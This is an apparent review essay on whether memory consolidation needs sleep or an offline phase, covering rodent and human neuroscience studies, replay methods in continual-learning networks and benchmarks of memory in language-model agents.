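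If lasting memory required sleep, people who stayed awake after learning should remember far less than people who slept. *The sleep benefit in episodic memory* (Berres and Erdfelder, 2021) combined hundreds of comparisons between people who slept after learning and people who spent the same time awake. The average benefit of sleep was 0.44 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who slept would remember more than a randomly chosen person who stayed awake about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sleep made no difference.

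In *Sleep deprivation and memory*, Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021) estimated that losing sleep before learning harms memory more than twice as much as losing sleep afterwards (0.62 versus 0.28 standard deviations). This is hard to explain if the main purpose of sleep is to consolidate the previous day's memories, and it suggests that sleep also prepares the brain to learn.

Effects this small are difficult to measure. An experiment needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and about 80 for a difference of 0.44. Few sleep laboratories test that many, so individual studies often disagree. Part of the benefit may also be unrelated to replay, since sleeping people take in nothing new that could interfere with what they just learned.

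Sleep's benefit to memory is real but too small to suggest that the brain stores nothing lasting without it. But most of these studies test memory within a few days, when the hippocampus may still hold it, so they provide little evidence about whether the neocortex could take over a memory in someone who never slept.

### One-trial learning in a familiar arena

Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, found that consolidation can take much less time than weeks. They trained 18 rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with six sand wells, each paired with a different flavour of food. At the start of a trial, a rat tasted one flavour, such as banana, and then had to find the well where more of it was buried. The other five wells held no food. Each session had one trial per flavour, and sessions were two days apart. The rats took about a month to learn the layout.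 In an earlier experiment, rats without a working hippocampus failed to learn it.

The researchers then replaced two of the flavours and their wells with new ones and gave the rats a single trial with each. The next day, the rats dug mainly in the correct new place. A day after that, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten rats and performed a sham operation on the other eight. After recovery, the rats with hippocampal damage still remembered both the old and the new pairs. They could not learn any further pairs, so they probably had not relearned the new ones after the operation. Within two days, a memory from a single trial had become independent of the hippocampus.

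Another experiment narrowed down how long consolidation takes. Rats lost the new pairs if the researchers destroyed the hippocampus three hours after the single trial, but kept them if the researchers waited 48 hours. (There were seven rats in one group and six in the other.) The researchers had arranged the schedule so that the first group would get little or no sleep in those three hours, while the second group had plenty of time to sleep. The result is good evidence against the claim that consolidation takes weeks, but it doesn't show whether consolidation needs sleep.

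The rats learned faster because they already knew the layout, which psychologists call a schema. When the same rats moved to a new arena in another room, they learned as slowly as they had the first time, so they had not just become better at the task. The researchers also trained nine other rats in two rooms. In one room each flavour stayed in its place, and in the other the places changed every two sessions. The rats then had one trial with new pairs of flavour and place in each room, and the next day they remembered only the pairs from the room with the stable layout.

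In a follow-up experiment, *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), learning new pairs in the familiar arena strongly activated genes linked to synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the neocortex at the front of the brain. Drugs that acted on this area could prevent the rats from learning new pairs and from recalling old ones. Schemas also help people. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* lists studies in which people remembered faces, objects, colours and film clips better when these fitted what they already knew.

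### Why familiar material is quick to learn

The rats seemed to contradict complementary learning systems theory, in which the neocortex has to learn slowly to protect what it already knows. McClelland (2013) replied in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* by returning to the network from the penguin simulation. After training it on 32 facts about plants and animals, he taught it one new animal at a time, without mixing in the old facts. The penguin again took many repetitions and damaged the network's knowledge of other animals. But a trout, which swims like the other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like the other birds, took few repetitions and did little damage. Mixing in the old facts slowed learning even for the trout and the cardinal.

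The learning rate was the same for all three animals. In a second simulation, McClelland compared the trout and the cardinal with invented creatures that combined features of plants and animals. At first the network was equally wrong about a trout and an invented creature. After five passes through the examples, it had learned much more about the trout, and the important weights had changed more.

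A chain of two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's answer to an input of 1 is a × b, the correct answer is 1, and a is zero because the input is new. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first training step raises a by 0.1 × b, which moves the answer from zero to 0.1 × b². If earlier learning has raised b to 2, one step covers 40% of the distance to the correct answer. If b is only 0.2, it covers 0.4%. Existing knowledge makes the later weight large, so a small change to the earlier one has a big effect. Conflicting facts slow learning. If the penguin's code has to move towards the birds to get one answer right and towards the fish to get another, the two changes partly cancel.

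The theory therefore still holds, but with an important change. How fast the neocortex can safely learn depends on how well the new material fits what it has already learned. McClelland admits that he and his colleagues did not emphasise this in 1995, when their example of new knowledge was an animal that did not fit the usual pattern. His simulations don't model the rats' arena, however, and he presents them as small steps towards an explanation.

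### Cortical traces from the first day

The neocortex may also start learning earlier than the theory suggests. Kitamura, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Engrams and circuits crucial for systems consolidation of a memory*, gave mice shocks in a cage and labelled the prefrontal cortex neurons that were active at the time. On the second day, the researchers switched these neurons on with light while the mice were in a different cage. The mice froze in fear, so the neurons already held some form of the memory.

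But the mice could not yet use it in the normal way. When they returned to the original cage on the second day, the labelled neurons were no more active than their neighbours, and switching them off did not affect the mice's fear. By about the 12th day, the labelled neurons were more active than their neighbours, and switching them off reduced the mice's fear. They had also grown more dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which neurons receive signals. The prefrontal neurons did not mature without signals from the hippocampal neurons that held the memory. Over the same period, the hippocampal neurons stopped responding to the cage, although activating them with light could still trigger the memory.

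The early trace was also necessary. When Kitamura and colleagues blocked signals to the prefrontal cortex from the region next to the hippocampus, only during the shocks, the mice remembered normally for at least a week, but their memory was impaired on days 15 and 22. In these mice, the neocortex started storing the memory immediately but took about two weeks to make it usable. The 1995 theory was therefore wrong in this case about when consolidation starts, but roughly right about how long it takes.

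People also show signs of early cortical learning. In *Functional and structural changes over learning indicate rapid build-up of neocortical memory*, Brodt, Beck and colleagues (2018) scanned 41 volunteers who learned where objects belonged. The volunteers did eight rounds of study and recall, in two sessions 13 hours apart. Ninety minutes after the first session, water diffused less freely in parts of their parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, a sign that the tissue's fine structure had changed. The change lasted at least 12 hours and was related to how much the volunteers improved between sessions. Diffusion scans can't show individual synapses, though. And because the volunteers had several rounds of practice, the study isn't evidence of cortical learning from a single event.

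Gattas, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of eight people with epilepsy as they looked at pictures. Signals went both ways between the hippocampus and the neocortex. For pictures that the patients could later tell apart from similar ones, more of the flow went from the hippocampus to the neocortex, so the neocortex may start learning from the hippocampus during the experience itself. The difference was small, and the recordings can't show whether any synapses changed.

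### Doubts about two separate systems

Cheng goes further and argues that the evidence for a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex is weak in general. Some patients with hippocampal damage have learned faces, associations and facts very quickly, which a slow neocortex should not be able to do without destroying older knowledge. Recalling an old memory can also make it depend on the hippocampus again. Mice that lacked an important form of synaptic change in CA3, the part of the hippocampus that is supposed to store events at once, remembered a frightening cage poorly three hours after a single visit, but as well as normal mice after 24 hours.

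Cheng also questions whether replay is a recording of experience. Rats sometimes "replay" routes they have never taken. In one experiment, the order in which cells fired while an animal rested predicted the order in which they would fire on a track it had not yet seen. He therefore suggests that the hippocampus already contains sequences and attaches new events to them.

Some of this evidence is uncertain. *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics*, whose authors reported some of the fast learning in patients, acknowledges that other researchers dispute it. The arena experiments also suggest that the hippocampus and cortex divide the work, because rats with hippocampal damage could recall cortical memories but could not form new ones of the same kind. The dispute matters less for AI than for neuroscience, because the argument for two speeds comes from what happens in networks with shared weights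 and would still apply to those networks if the brain divided the work differently.

### Rest periods of ten seconds

If replay consolidates memories, and animals replay while they are awake, some consolidation should happen during ordinary rest. *Consolidation of human skill linked to waking hippocampo-neocortical replay* (Buch, Claudino and colleagues, 2021) reports an example. Volunteers practised typing a short sequence of keys for ten seconds at a time, with ten-second rests in between. Early in training, most of their improvement appeared across the rests, with faster typing at the start of a new round than at the end of the previous one. Magnetic recordings of their brains during the rests showed patterns that matched the sequence but ran about 20 times faster than the typing. People with more of this replay also improved more.

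Critics have a simpler explanation, which is that people tire and slow down during ten seconds of rapid typing, then recover during the rest, and the recovery looks like learning. Gupta and Rickard (2022) argued in *Dissipation of reactive inhibition is sufficient to explain post-rest improvements in motor sequence learning* that this could account for the whole gain. Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *"Micro-offline gains" convey no benefit for motor skill learning*. People who trained with rests typed faster during training than those who trained without them, but the advantage disappeared when both groups were tested under the same conditions. The gains also appeared when every sequence was random and never repeated, so there was nothing for replay to consolidate.

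The second result is an especially strong objection, because the same gain appears even when there is no sequence to learn. Replay may well occur during short rests, and it may be useful, but the gains in typing speed are not good evidence that consolidation takes only seconds.

### Sleep in one part of the cortex

During non-REM sleep, which makes up most of a night, neurons in the neocortex alternate between firing and falling silent together. The silences, called OFF periods, usually last a fraction of a second. They can also occur while an animal is awake. *Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep* describes awake, active rats in which small groups of cortical neurons went into a sleep-like state. This "local sleep" became more common the longer the rats stayed awake. Local sleep is harder to study in people. OFF periods are its clearest sign, but *Does the Mind Wander When the Brain Takes a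 Break?* reports that only electrodes inside the brain can detect them, so most human studies look for the slow waves that accompany them.

These observations did not show whether local sleep serves any of the functions of real sleep. Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, tested this by producing OFF periods with light. They kept mice awake for five hours by giving them new objects to explore. For the last half-hour, pulses of light silenced neurons in a small area on one side of the brain, at first once a second for 180 milliseconds and later three times a second for 80 to 100 milliseconds. The area was therefore silent for 18% of the first stage and 24% to 30% of the second, while the mice continued to explore.

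When the mice finally slept, the treated area seemed to need less sleep. Its slow waves, which normally grow stronger after a long time awake, were weaker than those in the matching area on the other side. This happened in two kinds of genetically modified mice that responded to the light in different ways (ten of one and nine of the other), but not in five ordinary mice. A steady reduction in firing of about the same size had no significant effect in six other mice, so the alternation seems to matter. In another experiment, with eight mice per group, the treated side had lower levels of two chemical markers of synaptic strength, as it would after real sleep, even though the mice had not slept.

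The last experiment tested memory. Mice explored a box with the same floor texture on both sides, then returned 24 hours later to find a new texture on one side. Mice that remember the old texture spend more time on the new one. After the first visit, nine mice were free to sleep and 21 had to stay awake for an hour. In eight of those 21, light produced OFF periods during that hour on both sides of the brain, in areas that handle touch and movement. The other 13 remembered less than the mice that slept, but the eight with OFF periods did about as well as the sleepers.

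This is the best evidence that consolidation does not require the whole brain to go offline. But the treated areas did go offline for a fraction of a second at a time, so the experiment replaced one long pause with thousands of short local ones. It replaced only one hour of sleep, and the mice had most of a day to sleep before the test. Driessen and colleagues recorded only from the neocortex, so it is unclear whether the hippocampus replayed anything. They think full sleep is probably still necessary for memories that involve circuits across the whole brain.

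Dolphins and some birds can sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays alert. Evolution has made going offline less disruptive for these animals, but the sleeping half still has to stop its normal work.

### What carries over to machines

A brain uses the same set of synapses for learning, seeing, moving and staying alive. If replay and perception compete for the same neurons, the brain has to alternate between them, whether it replays for a whole night or a tenth of a second. Unlike a brain, an AI model can be copied, so a company can avoid this conflict by training a copy while the original keeps serving users, then switching to the copy.

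A brain's records are also poor, because the hippocampal trace fades and replay can include things that never happened. A computer can store its experiences exactly and keep them for as long as the law and its owner allow. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, for example, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) gave a network inspired by local sleep a store of up to 1,000 unaltered training examples. Because exact records don't fade, a machine can consolidate immediately or wait until it has more evidence.

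A brain also cannot pause in the middle of learning, or restore yesterday's synapses if the night's consolidation went badly. A company can save a checkpoint of its model before each update, test the result and restore the old version if something important got worse. This makes larger changes less risky, provided that the tests detect the damage. Some of the brain's delay may also be purely biological. The prefrontal neurons in mice grew new spines as they matured, which takes days, whereas a computer can change a weight as soon as it has calculated the new value.

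The effect of prior knowledge does carry over to AI systems, because McClelland found it in an artificial network. A language model that has read much of the internet has an enormous schema, so many new facts should fit it, as the trout did, and need little protection. But the experiences that matter most during deployment may conflict with it, as the penguin did. Users often correct a model because what it already knows led it to the wrong answer, and fast learning does the most harm to related knowledge in those cases.

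The machine's advantages do not give it more experience to learn from. In one of the experiments by Tse and colleagues, the rats learned the layout in 14 sessions, with one trial per flavour in each, and then learned each new pair in a single trial. Most of the month was spent waiting between sessions, which a computer could skip. But a machine that needed thousands of trials to learn the same layout would still need a source for those trials.

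## Does an offline phase add anything that continuous replay does not?

Animals replay memories both asleep and awake, so the effect of replay is hard to separate from the effect of the pause that sleep provides. Researchers can separate the two in an artificial network by having it replay old examples either during a pause or while new examples keep arriving. Experiments so far suggest that replay prevents most of the forgetting and that the pause is optional. But an offline phase can reduce computation, and a system may generalise better if it reworks its memories after storing them.

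### Replay through idle connections

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a network inspired by local sleep in awake animals. They wanted the network to train on old examples while it worked, without disturbing its answers about the current input.

The network has two hidden layers, with 512 and 256 units. In each layer, a k-winner-take-all rule keeps the 10% of units that are most strongly activated and sets the rest to zero, so about 51 of the 512 units are active for any one image. New images arrive in batches of 16, and many units stay inactive for the whole batch.

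A mask lets replay change a connection only if its sending or receiving unit is silent for all 16 images in the current batch. If the sending unit is silent, the change doesn't affect those images, because a connection contributes its weight times the sending unit's activity, which is zero. If only the receiving unit is silent, a large change could make it active. For example, suppose four units have inputs of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0, and only the two with the largest inputs become active. Replay can alter the third unit's input without any effect as long as it stays below 2. The method did not enforce this limit, but each replay update changed the hidden activity for only about 0.3% of the current images. The mask doesn't cover the output layer, which has to keep adjusting so that old and new classes stay in balance.

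Only 20–30% of the units that an old image activated happened to be silent for the current batch, which left little room for replay. The researchers therefore added a rotation rule that bars every unit active in one batch from competing in the next. This raised the share to about 53%, but it means the network has to process each training batch with its second-best units. The rule is switched off for testing.

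### Continuous replay against an offline night

The main test was split-MNIST, which divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. After learning the tasks in order, the network has to tell all ten digits apart without being told which task an image belongs to. The network kept 1,000 old images in a replay buffer. With continuous replay, it trained on 16 stored images alongside every 16 new ones. With an offline night, it paused after each pass through a task's images to train on 20 batches of 256 stored images.

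| Method | Accuracy with five passes per task (%) | Accuracy with one pass per task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Offline night | 89.0 | 76.9 |
| Continuous replay alone | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| Continuous replay with the mask | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| Continuous replay with rotation | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Continuous replay with both | 91.6 | 91.8 |

Without replay, the network scored about what it would if it knew only the last two digits. Either form of replay prevented most of this forgetting. With five passes, the full system beat the offline night by 2.6 points, but by only 0.3 points on a second set of held-out images. The night's results also varied a lot between runs, so it is safest to call this a tie.

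The gap is much larger in the single-pass test, at 15 points, but the offline version may have done badly there because it had only one night per task. The result shows that rare replay works poorly and is only weaker evidence against offline replay itself. In the five-pass test, adding nights to the full system raised its accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4%. Some of that gain may come from the additional replay, since the version with nights trained on more old examples in total.

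Rotation accounts for most of the advantage over plain continuous replay. Even suppressing the same number of units at random gave 91.1% accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from suppressing different units in turn. The mask raised accuracy by about three points without rotation, but added almost nothing with it unless the replay batches were tiny. With only two old images per batch, three of six runs without the mask ended below 60%, while all six with the mask stayed above 75%. The mask also kept the network's predictions steadier during training. A replay update changed 0.33% of current predictions with both the mask and rotation, and 4.39% with neither.

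For a deployed system, accuracy during learning matters as well as accuracy at the end. When Zhang and colleagues tested the network on each new batch before training on it, the full system got 97.7% right and the version with offline nights got 87.6%. After a switch to a new task, accuracy on the old tasks fell by as much as 38 points in the offline version, compared with 1.5 in the full system. The night reversed the loss, but users would have had the less accurate model until then.

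Continuous replay used 2.2 times as many old examples as the nightly phases did. The extra examples don't explain its accuracy, because a version with half as much replay still scored about 91%. But continuous replay made 35 times as many separate updates, and training took 8.8 minutes instead of 1.4 on one processor thread. The code was not optimised, so the true difference in time may be smaller.

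### Buffer size and harder images

The full system's lead over other replay methods depended on the size of the buffer. The table compares it with plain replay and DER++, which also replay continuously but use standard gradient training, without the mask or rotation. DER++ also stores the network's earlier outputs for each old example and trains the network to reproduce them. The table shows the offline night for a narrower network that suited it better.

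| Images in the buffer | Mask and rotation (%) | Offline night (%) | Plain replay (%) | DER++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 68.5 | 77.1 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| 5,000 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 | 95.7 |

The mask and rotation helped most when the network could keep only about 20 old images per digit. With 500 per digit, both standard methods did better. DER++ also scored higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, at 30.7% against 28.4% for the full system and 25.1% for the offline night. All three scores are poor, though above the 10% expected from guessing.

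This result limits the value of the mask and rotation, but it doesn't support an offline phase, because the methods that performed better also replay while new data arrives. Part of the difference comes from Zhang and colleagues' learning rule, which was designed to resemble the cortex. When they added rotation to a network with standard training, its single-pass accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.7%.

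All these networks are tiny, which is a more serious limitation. In a transformer, the same weights process every token, so a connection is idle only if one of its units is inactive for every token in the text. If each unit were active at random 10% of the time, the chance that it stayed inactive through 16 inputs would be 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. Over 1,000 tokens it would be practically zero. Real activity isn't random, and in these experiments 51–83% of units were inactive for a whole batch. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few sub-networks, might leave whole experts idle. But their developers usually train them to spread tokens evenly across experts, which would leave fewer idle experts for replay to use.

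### Refining memories after storing them

Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, argue that a separate phase is necessary for a different reason. During an experience, a brain can't tell which details will matter, so it has to record as many as possible. But to generalise well, it should keep only the details that help it predict. They argue that the same stored code can't do both at once, so the brain records first and compresses later. They call this predictive forgetting.

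Their argument rests on a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between how well a system does on its training examples and on new ones:

gap ≤ roughly √((I + C) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and I is the information a stored code holds about its input beyond what the outcome reveals. For a photograph labelled "cat", that includes the lighting and the furniture. C measures how much the weights that produce the codes depend on the particular training examples. Compression lowers I and so lowers the limit, but by less when C is large. If I falls from 8 to 2, the limit falls by 42% when C is 1 but by only 3% when C is 100. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

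The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. In one, a frozen network turned images into codes, a classifier learned to label the codes, and a small "refiner" network then adjusted each code in a few steps without seeing the image again. Refinement improved accuracy and narrowed the generalisation gap on five image datasets. On MNIST, one of the five, the researchers tried to get the same benefit with online regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising details while it first learns. They tested dropout, which switches off units at random, and a penalty on the amount of information in the codes. Stronger regularisation narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy, and no setting matched the refiner on both measures.

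A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied the size of the codes. Classifiers trained on refined codes did better on new images when each code had at least 256 numbers. With fewer than 64, refinement made little difference, because small codes had little room for irrelevant detail.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. Split-MNIST tests whether a network forgets old classes as it learns new ones. Fountas and colleagues taught all the classes together and tested whether the system did as well on new images as on familiar ones. A network could remember every task and still have a large generalisation gap, or forget its first task completely and have no gap on its last.

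Fountas and colleagues also did not test a system that refined or replayed old codes between new inputs. In their image experiment, "offline" means only that the refiner doesn't look at the original image again. The system doesn't have to stop working, and the refiner processed each test image's code before the classifier answered. In the standard set-up, the refiner had also learned from labelled images that the classifier never trained on, which could explain part of the gain over the classifier alone.

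Their theoretical argument is that one code can't be both detailed and compressed. But a system can keep two codes, as complementary learning systems theory suggests the brain does. It could then compress a memory seconds after storing it, while still taking in new ones. So there is good reason to rework memories after an experience, but neither this argument nor the experiments show that doing so needs a pause.

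### Remembering the oldest of 1,000 classes

Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, tested replay on a longer sequence of 50 tasks, each with 20 of the 1,000 classes of photographs. The system used a frozen image model, either DINOv2 or I-JEPA, and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. In the version with a "sleep" phase, the classifier trained on a mix of stored examples from old and new tasks. The table shows accuracy on the five oldest tasks at the end of the sequence.

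| Training | With DINOv2 (%) | With I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 65.8 | 25.9 |
| Replay of all tasks so far | 83.5 | 77.2 |
| Replay of the last five tasks only | 41.2 | 0.0 |
| All 1,000 classes together | 84.4 | 78.5 |

With DINOv2, replay recovered 17.7 of the 18.6 points that separate sequential training from joint training. This is strong support for replay, but not for an offline phase. No version replayed the same examples while new ones were arriving, so any benefit of the pause cannot be separated from the benefit of replay.

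The version that replayed only the last five tasks did worse than no replay at all, because replaying recent classes pushed the classifier further from the old ones. So a phase set aside for replay can do harm if it covers the wrong material. The amount of old material stored matters less, since three examples per class were enough for 78.8% with DINOv2. Mouchon ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little. The image model was frozen, so only the final classifier could forget, which makes this an easier problem than updating a whole network.

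### When the data stream does not wait

Researchers used to test most continual learning methods with unlimited training time, even though new data keeps arriving during training. Two studies from 2023 changed this. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) let every method store all its past data but limited how much it could train. Prabhu and colleagues pointed out that storing one well-known image dataset costs at most six cents a month, while training on it once costs about $100.

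In the largest test, 60,000 new images arrived at each of 20 steps, on top of 1.2 million old ones. The compute budget allowed training on 600,000 images per step, which was 40% of the stored images at the fifth step and 25% at the last. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat simple replay, which draws old and new examples at random, in equal numbers from each class. Methods that select examples by other criteria had to use half their compute on the selection. Distillation, which trains the model to match the outputs of an earlier version of itself, used a third of its compute to produce those outputs.

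The penalty was large on a collection of landmark photographs in date order, where distillation reached 26.4% and simple replay 35.7%. In another comparison on the same photographs, making the computing budget ten times larger cut distillation's final deficit from 11.4 points to 3.9. This suggests that distillation lost mainly because it had too little computing.

*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on data that arrived at a fixed speed. The data were 39 million photographs in date order, and the model had to guess which of 712 locations each one showed. It received them in batches of 128 and made its guesses for each batch before training on it. Simple replay was just fast enough to train on every batch. A method that needs k times as much computing as simple replay can train on only one batch in k, and an older version of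 the model makes the guesses while the new one trains.

| Method | Addition to simple replay | Relative computing | Accuracy with 10,000 stored images (%) | Accuracy with 40,000 stored images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | None | 1 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | Different loss for new examples | 1 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| LwF | Distillation from an earlier model | 1.3 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | Penalty on changing important weights | 2 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
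| MIR | Selection of examples to replay | 2.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | Three copies of the model, to tune the learning rate | 3 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| GSS | Selection of varied examples to store | 6 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

Methods that need more computation do worse partly because they skip most of the data and partly because their answers come from an outdated model. They also gain less from the computation they do. When Ghunaim and colleagues slowed the stream to suit each slower method and let simple replay use the spare time for more training, simple replay still did better, beating GSS by 17 points and MIR by 11. A larger buffer helped every method, but quadrupling its size gave simple replay only about two more points.

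This test mainly measures how well a model adapts to the next photographs, which tend to resemble recent ones. Replaying recently seen examples works well for this, but in Mouchon's experiment it ruined memory of the oldest classes. A deployed system has to adapt to new data and remember old classes, so neither score is enough alone.

*DuoCL* (2026) describes the mismatch between a method and its data stream with a single ratio:

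ρ = computing needed to learn from each new batch / computing available before the next one arrives

If ρ is above 1 and the system queues the batches it can't process, the queue grows until it fills the memory. Suppose 1,000 examples arrive each second and ρ is 2.5. The system learns from 400 of them, so the queue grows by 600 a second and fills a memory of a million examples in 28 minutes. An offline phase can clear such a queue only if the stream has quiet periods and the system has enough compute to process the whole day's data. Otherwise the system has to skip examples, use a method that needs less compute or run on more hardware.

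Other recent work adds further limits. *Ferret* (2025) plans how to divide a network's layers into stages for training, given the available memory and the time between data arrivals. *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (2025) sets budgets for memory, computing and the share of labeled examples, for models that train across many devices without pooling their data.

### Replay during idle hours

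The best practical argument for an offline phase is that it can move heavy computation to times when the hardware would otherwise be idle. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023) designed *SIESTA* for devices such as phones and home robots, which have idle hours while they charge. An earlier method, REMIND, replayed 50 old examples with every new one. SIESTA postpones all replay until a sleep phase and makes only an update that needs very little computation while the device is awake.

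That update changes only the output layer, where each class has its own set of weights. These are a running average of the codes for the class's examples. If the class has had c examples and the next one has code z, then

new weights = (c × old weights + z) / (c + 1)

The tenth example of a class moves that class's weights a tenth of the way towards the example's code, without changing the weights of other classes. During sleep, the system trains its upper layers on a mixture of stored examples, with a cap on the number of updates. It learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in 1.9 hours on one GPU. It matched a network trained on all the classes together, as long as neither trained on altered copies of the images, a common way to improve accuracy.

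SIESTA suggests that a system can postpone replay with little loss of final accuracy, if it has a way to learn in the meantime that takes little compute. It doesn't show that postponing replay improves learning. The benefit is efficiency, which fits with continuous replay's longer training time in the split-MNIST test. That benefit also depends on how people use the system. A phone is idle most nights, but an online service with users in every time zone may never be idle, so its owner would have to train a copy instead.

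### What is known about language models

There is good evidence that replay helps language models. In *TiC-LM*, models trained on 113 monthly updates forgot a lot of older material without it. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied when to replay, in models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Most methods replay after a fixed number of training steps, but the same number of steps can change a model a little or a lot. *FOREVER* instead measures time by the size of the weight updates and spaces replay along a curve based on human forgetting. This reduced forgetting on three benchmarks. A replay schedule can therefore follow changes in the model and does not need a fixed daily cycle.

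Replay is expensive at this scale too. In *CaLLM* (2026), it roughly doubled the training time on a series of language tasks, to 126 hours. For a small model that learns from one user's work, the delay could still be short. *When and What to Teach* (2026) updates a web-browsing agent with three billion weights after individual episodes. For training on pairs of better and worse answers, it counts eight operations per weight for every token. An update on 10,000 tokens would then take

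8 × 3 billion × 10,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

or 2.4 seconds on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Replaying an equal number of old tokens would double that to about five seconds. Training only a small set of added weights saves less than one might expect, because every token still has to pass through the full model. The agent trained only on the current episode, without replay, so the study is evidence about cost and says little about long-term memory.

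There is much less evidence about an offline phase for language models. *Language Models Need Sleep* reported gains from a sleep phase that also added weights and self-generated training text. Fountas and colleagues tested their refiner on an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The refiner rewrote the model's temporary record of the text it was reading, which narrowed the generalisation gap on school mathematics problems. But the model's weights stayed frozen while the refiner trained, so the experiment did not test whether those weights could absorb new knowledge without losing the old.

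A direct test would train two copies of a large model on the same long stream of data, with the same stored examples to replay and the same total compute. One copy would replay the examples between new inputs, and the other only in a separate offline phase. None of these studies made that comparison in a language model, so the evidence that the offline phase is optional still comes mainly from small image networks.

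## Do today's agents learn from experience without changing their weights?

If memory stores and frequent retraining are enough, agents must be able to learn on the job from context and notes alone between retrainings. Customer testimonials for commercial memory products are weak evidence that they can. Several benchmarks published since June 2026 test this ability more directly, on agents whose weights stay fixed. The first results were mostly discouraging, but one of them already no longer holds for newer models.

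### Separating learning from capability

Most benchmarks start the model fresh on each task, so they can't show whether one task helped it with the next. Running the tasks in sequence isn't enough, because a strong model can score well throughout without learning anything, and scores can rise simply if later tasks are easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both difficulties by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run, it keeps whatever it has accumulated from earlier tasks. In the other, the researchers reset it before every task. For each task,

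gain = score with memory of earlier tasks − score without it

The task's difficulty and the model's prior ability affect both scores, so these effects largely cancel out. The table gives invented scores for two models on four tasks. The second and fourth tasks are harder.

| Task | Model A without memory | Model A with memory | Model B without memory | Model B with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
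| 2 | 60 | 62 | 30 | 42 |
| 3 | 80 | 84 | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 66 | 30 | 58 |
| Average | 70 | 73 | 40 | 55 |

Model A is better than Model B at every task but learns less, gaining an average of 3 points from memory compared with Model B's 15. Model A's score with memory falls from 80 on the first task to 66 on the last, although its gain from memory grows from 0 to 6 points.

A strong model also has less room to improve, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the difference between the maximum score and the system's average score without memory. If the maximum is 100, Model A gains 3 of a possible 30 points, or 10%, and Model B gains 15 of a possible 60, or 25%.

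Gain can also mislead when read without the score, because a system that does terribly without memory can improve a lot and still be bad. In one of the benchmark's sequences, agents had to predict how long groups of patients would survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of any system, but its predictions were worse on average than predicting the overall survival rate for every group.

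### Six sequences of related tasks

Asawa and colleagues built six sequences of tasks with hidden regularities that a model could not know from its training but could discover along the way. Stringing together problems from existing tests would not have worked, because solving one problem in a mathematics contest teaches little about the next. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience ought to help.

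| Sequence | Length | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | How two code libraries are organised and tested |
| Disease studies | 20 reports | How traits that five studies record differently predict survival |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean |
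| Poker | 120 hands | How three types of opponent with fixed strategies play |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | How demand grows for each kind of product and place |

In the database sequence, an agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. The score for a correct answer is the share of the 15 queries the agent left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. The agent might discover, for example, that the database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. After 20 questions, the researchers rename a table and add a column of updated prices next to the old one, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

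Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did best here. Using Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44% of the possible improvement.

The simplest system in the study, plain context, keeps the whole history in the model's context for as long as it fits. In the notepad system, the model maintains its own structured notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after every task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows. The table shows the average over all six sequences for the two models tested with the most systems.

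| Model | System | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 | 18 |
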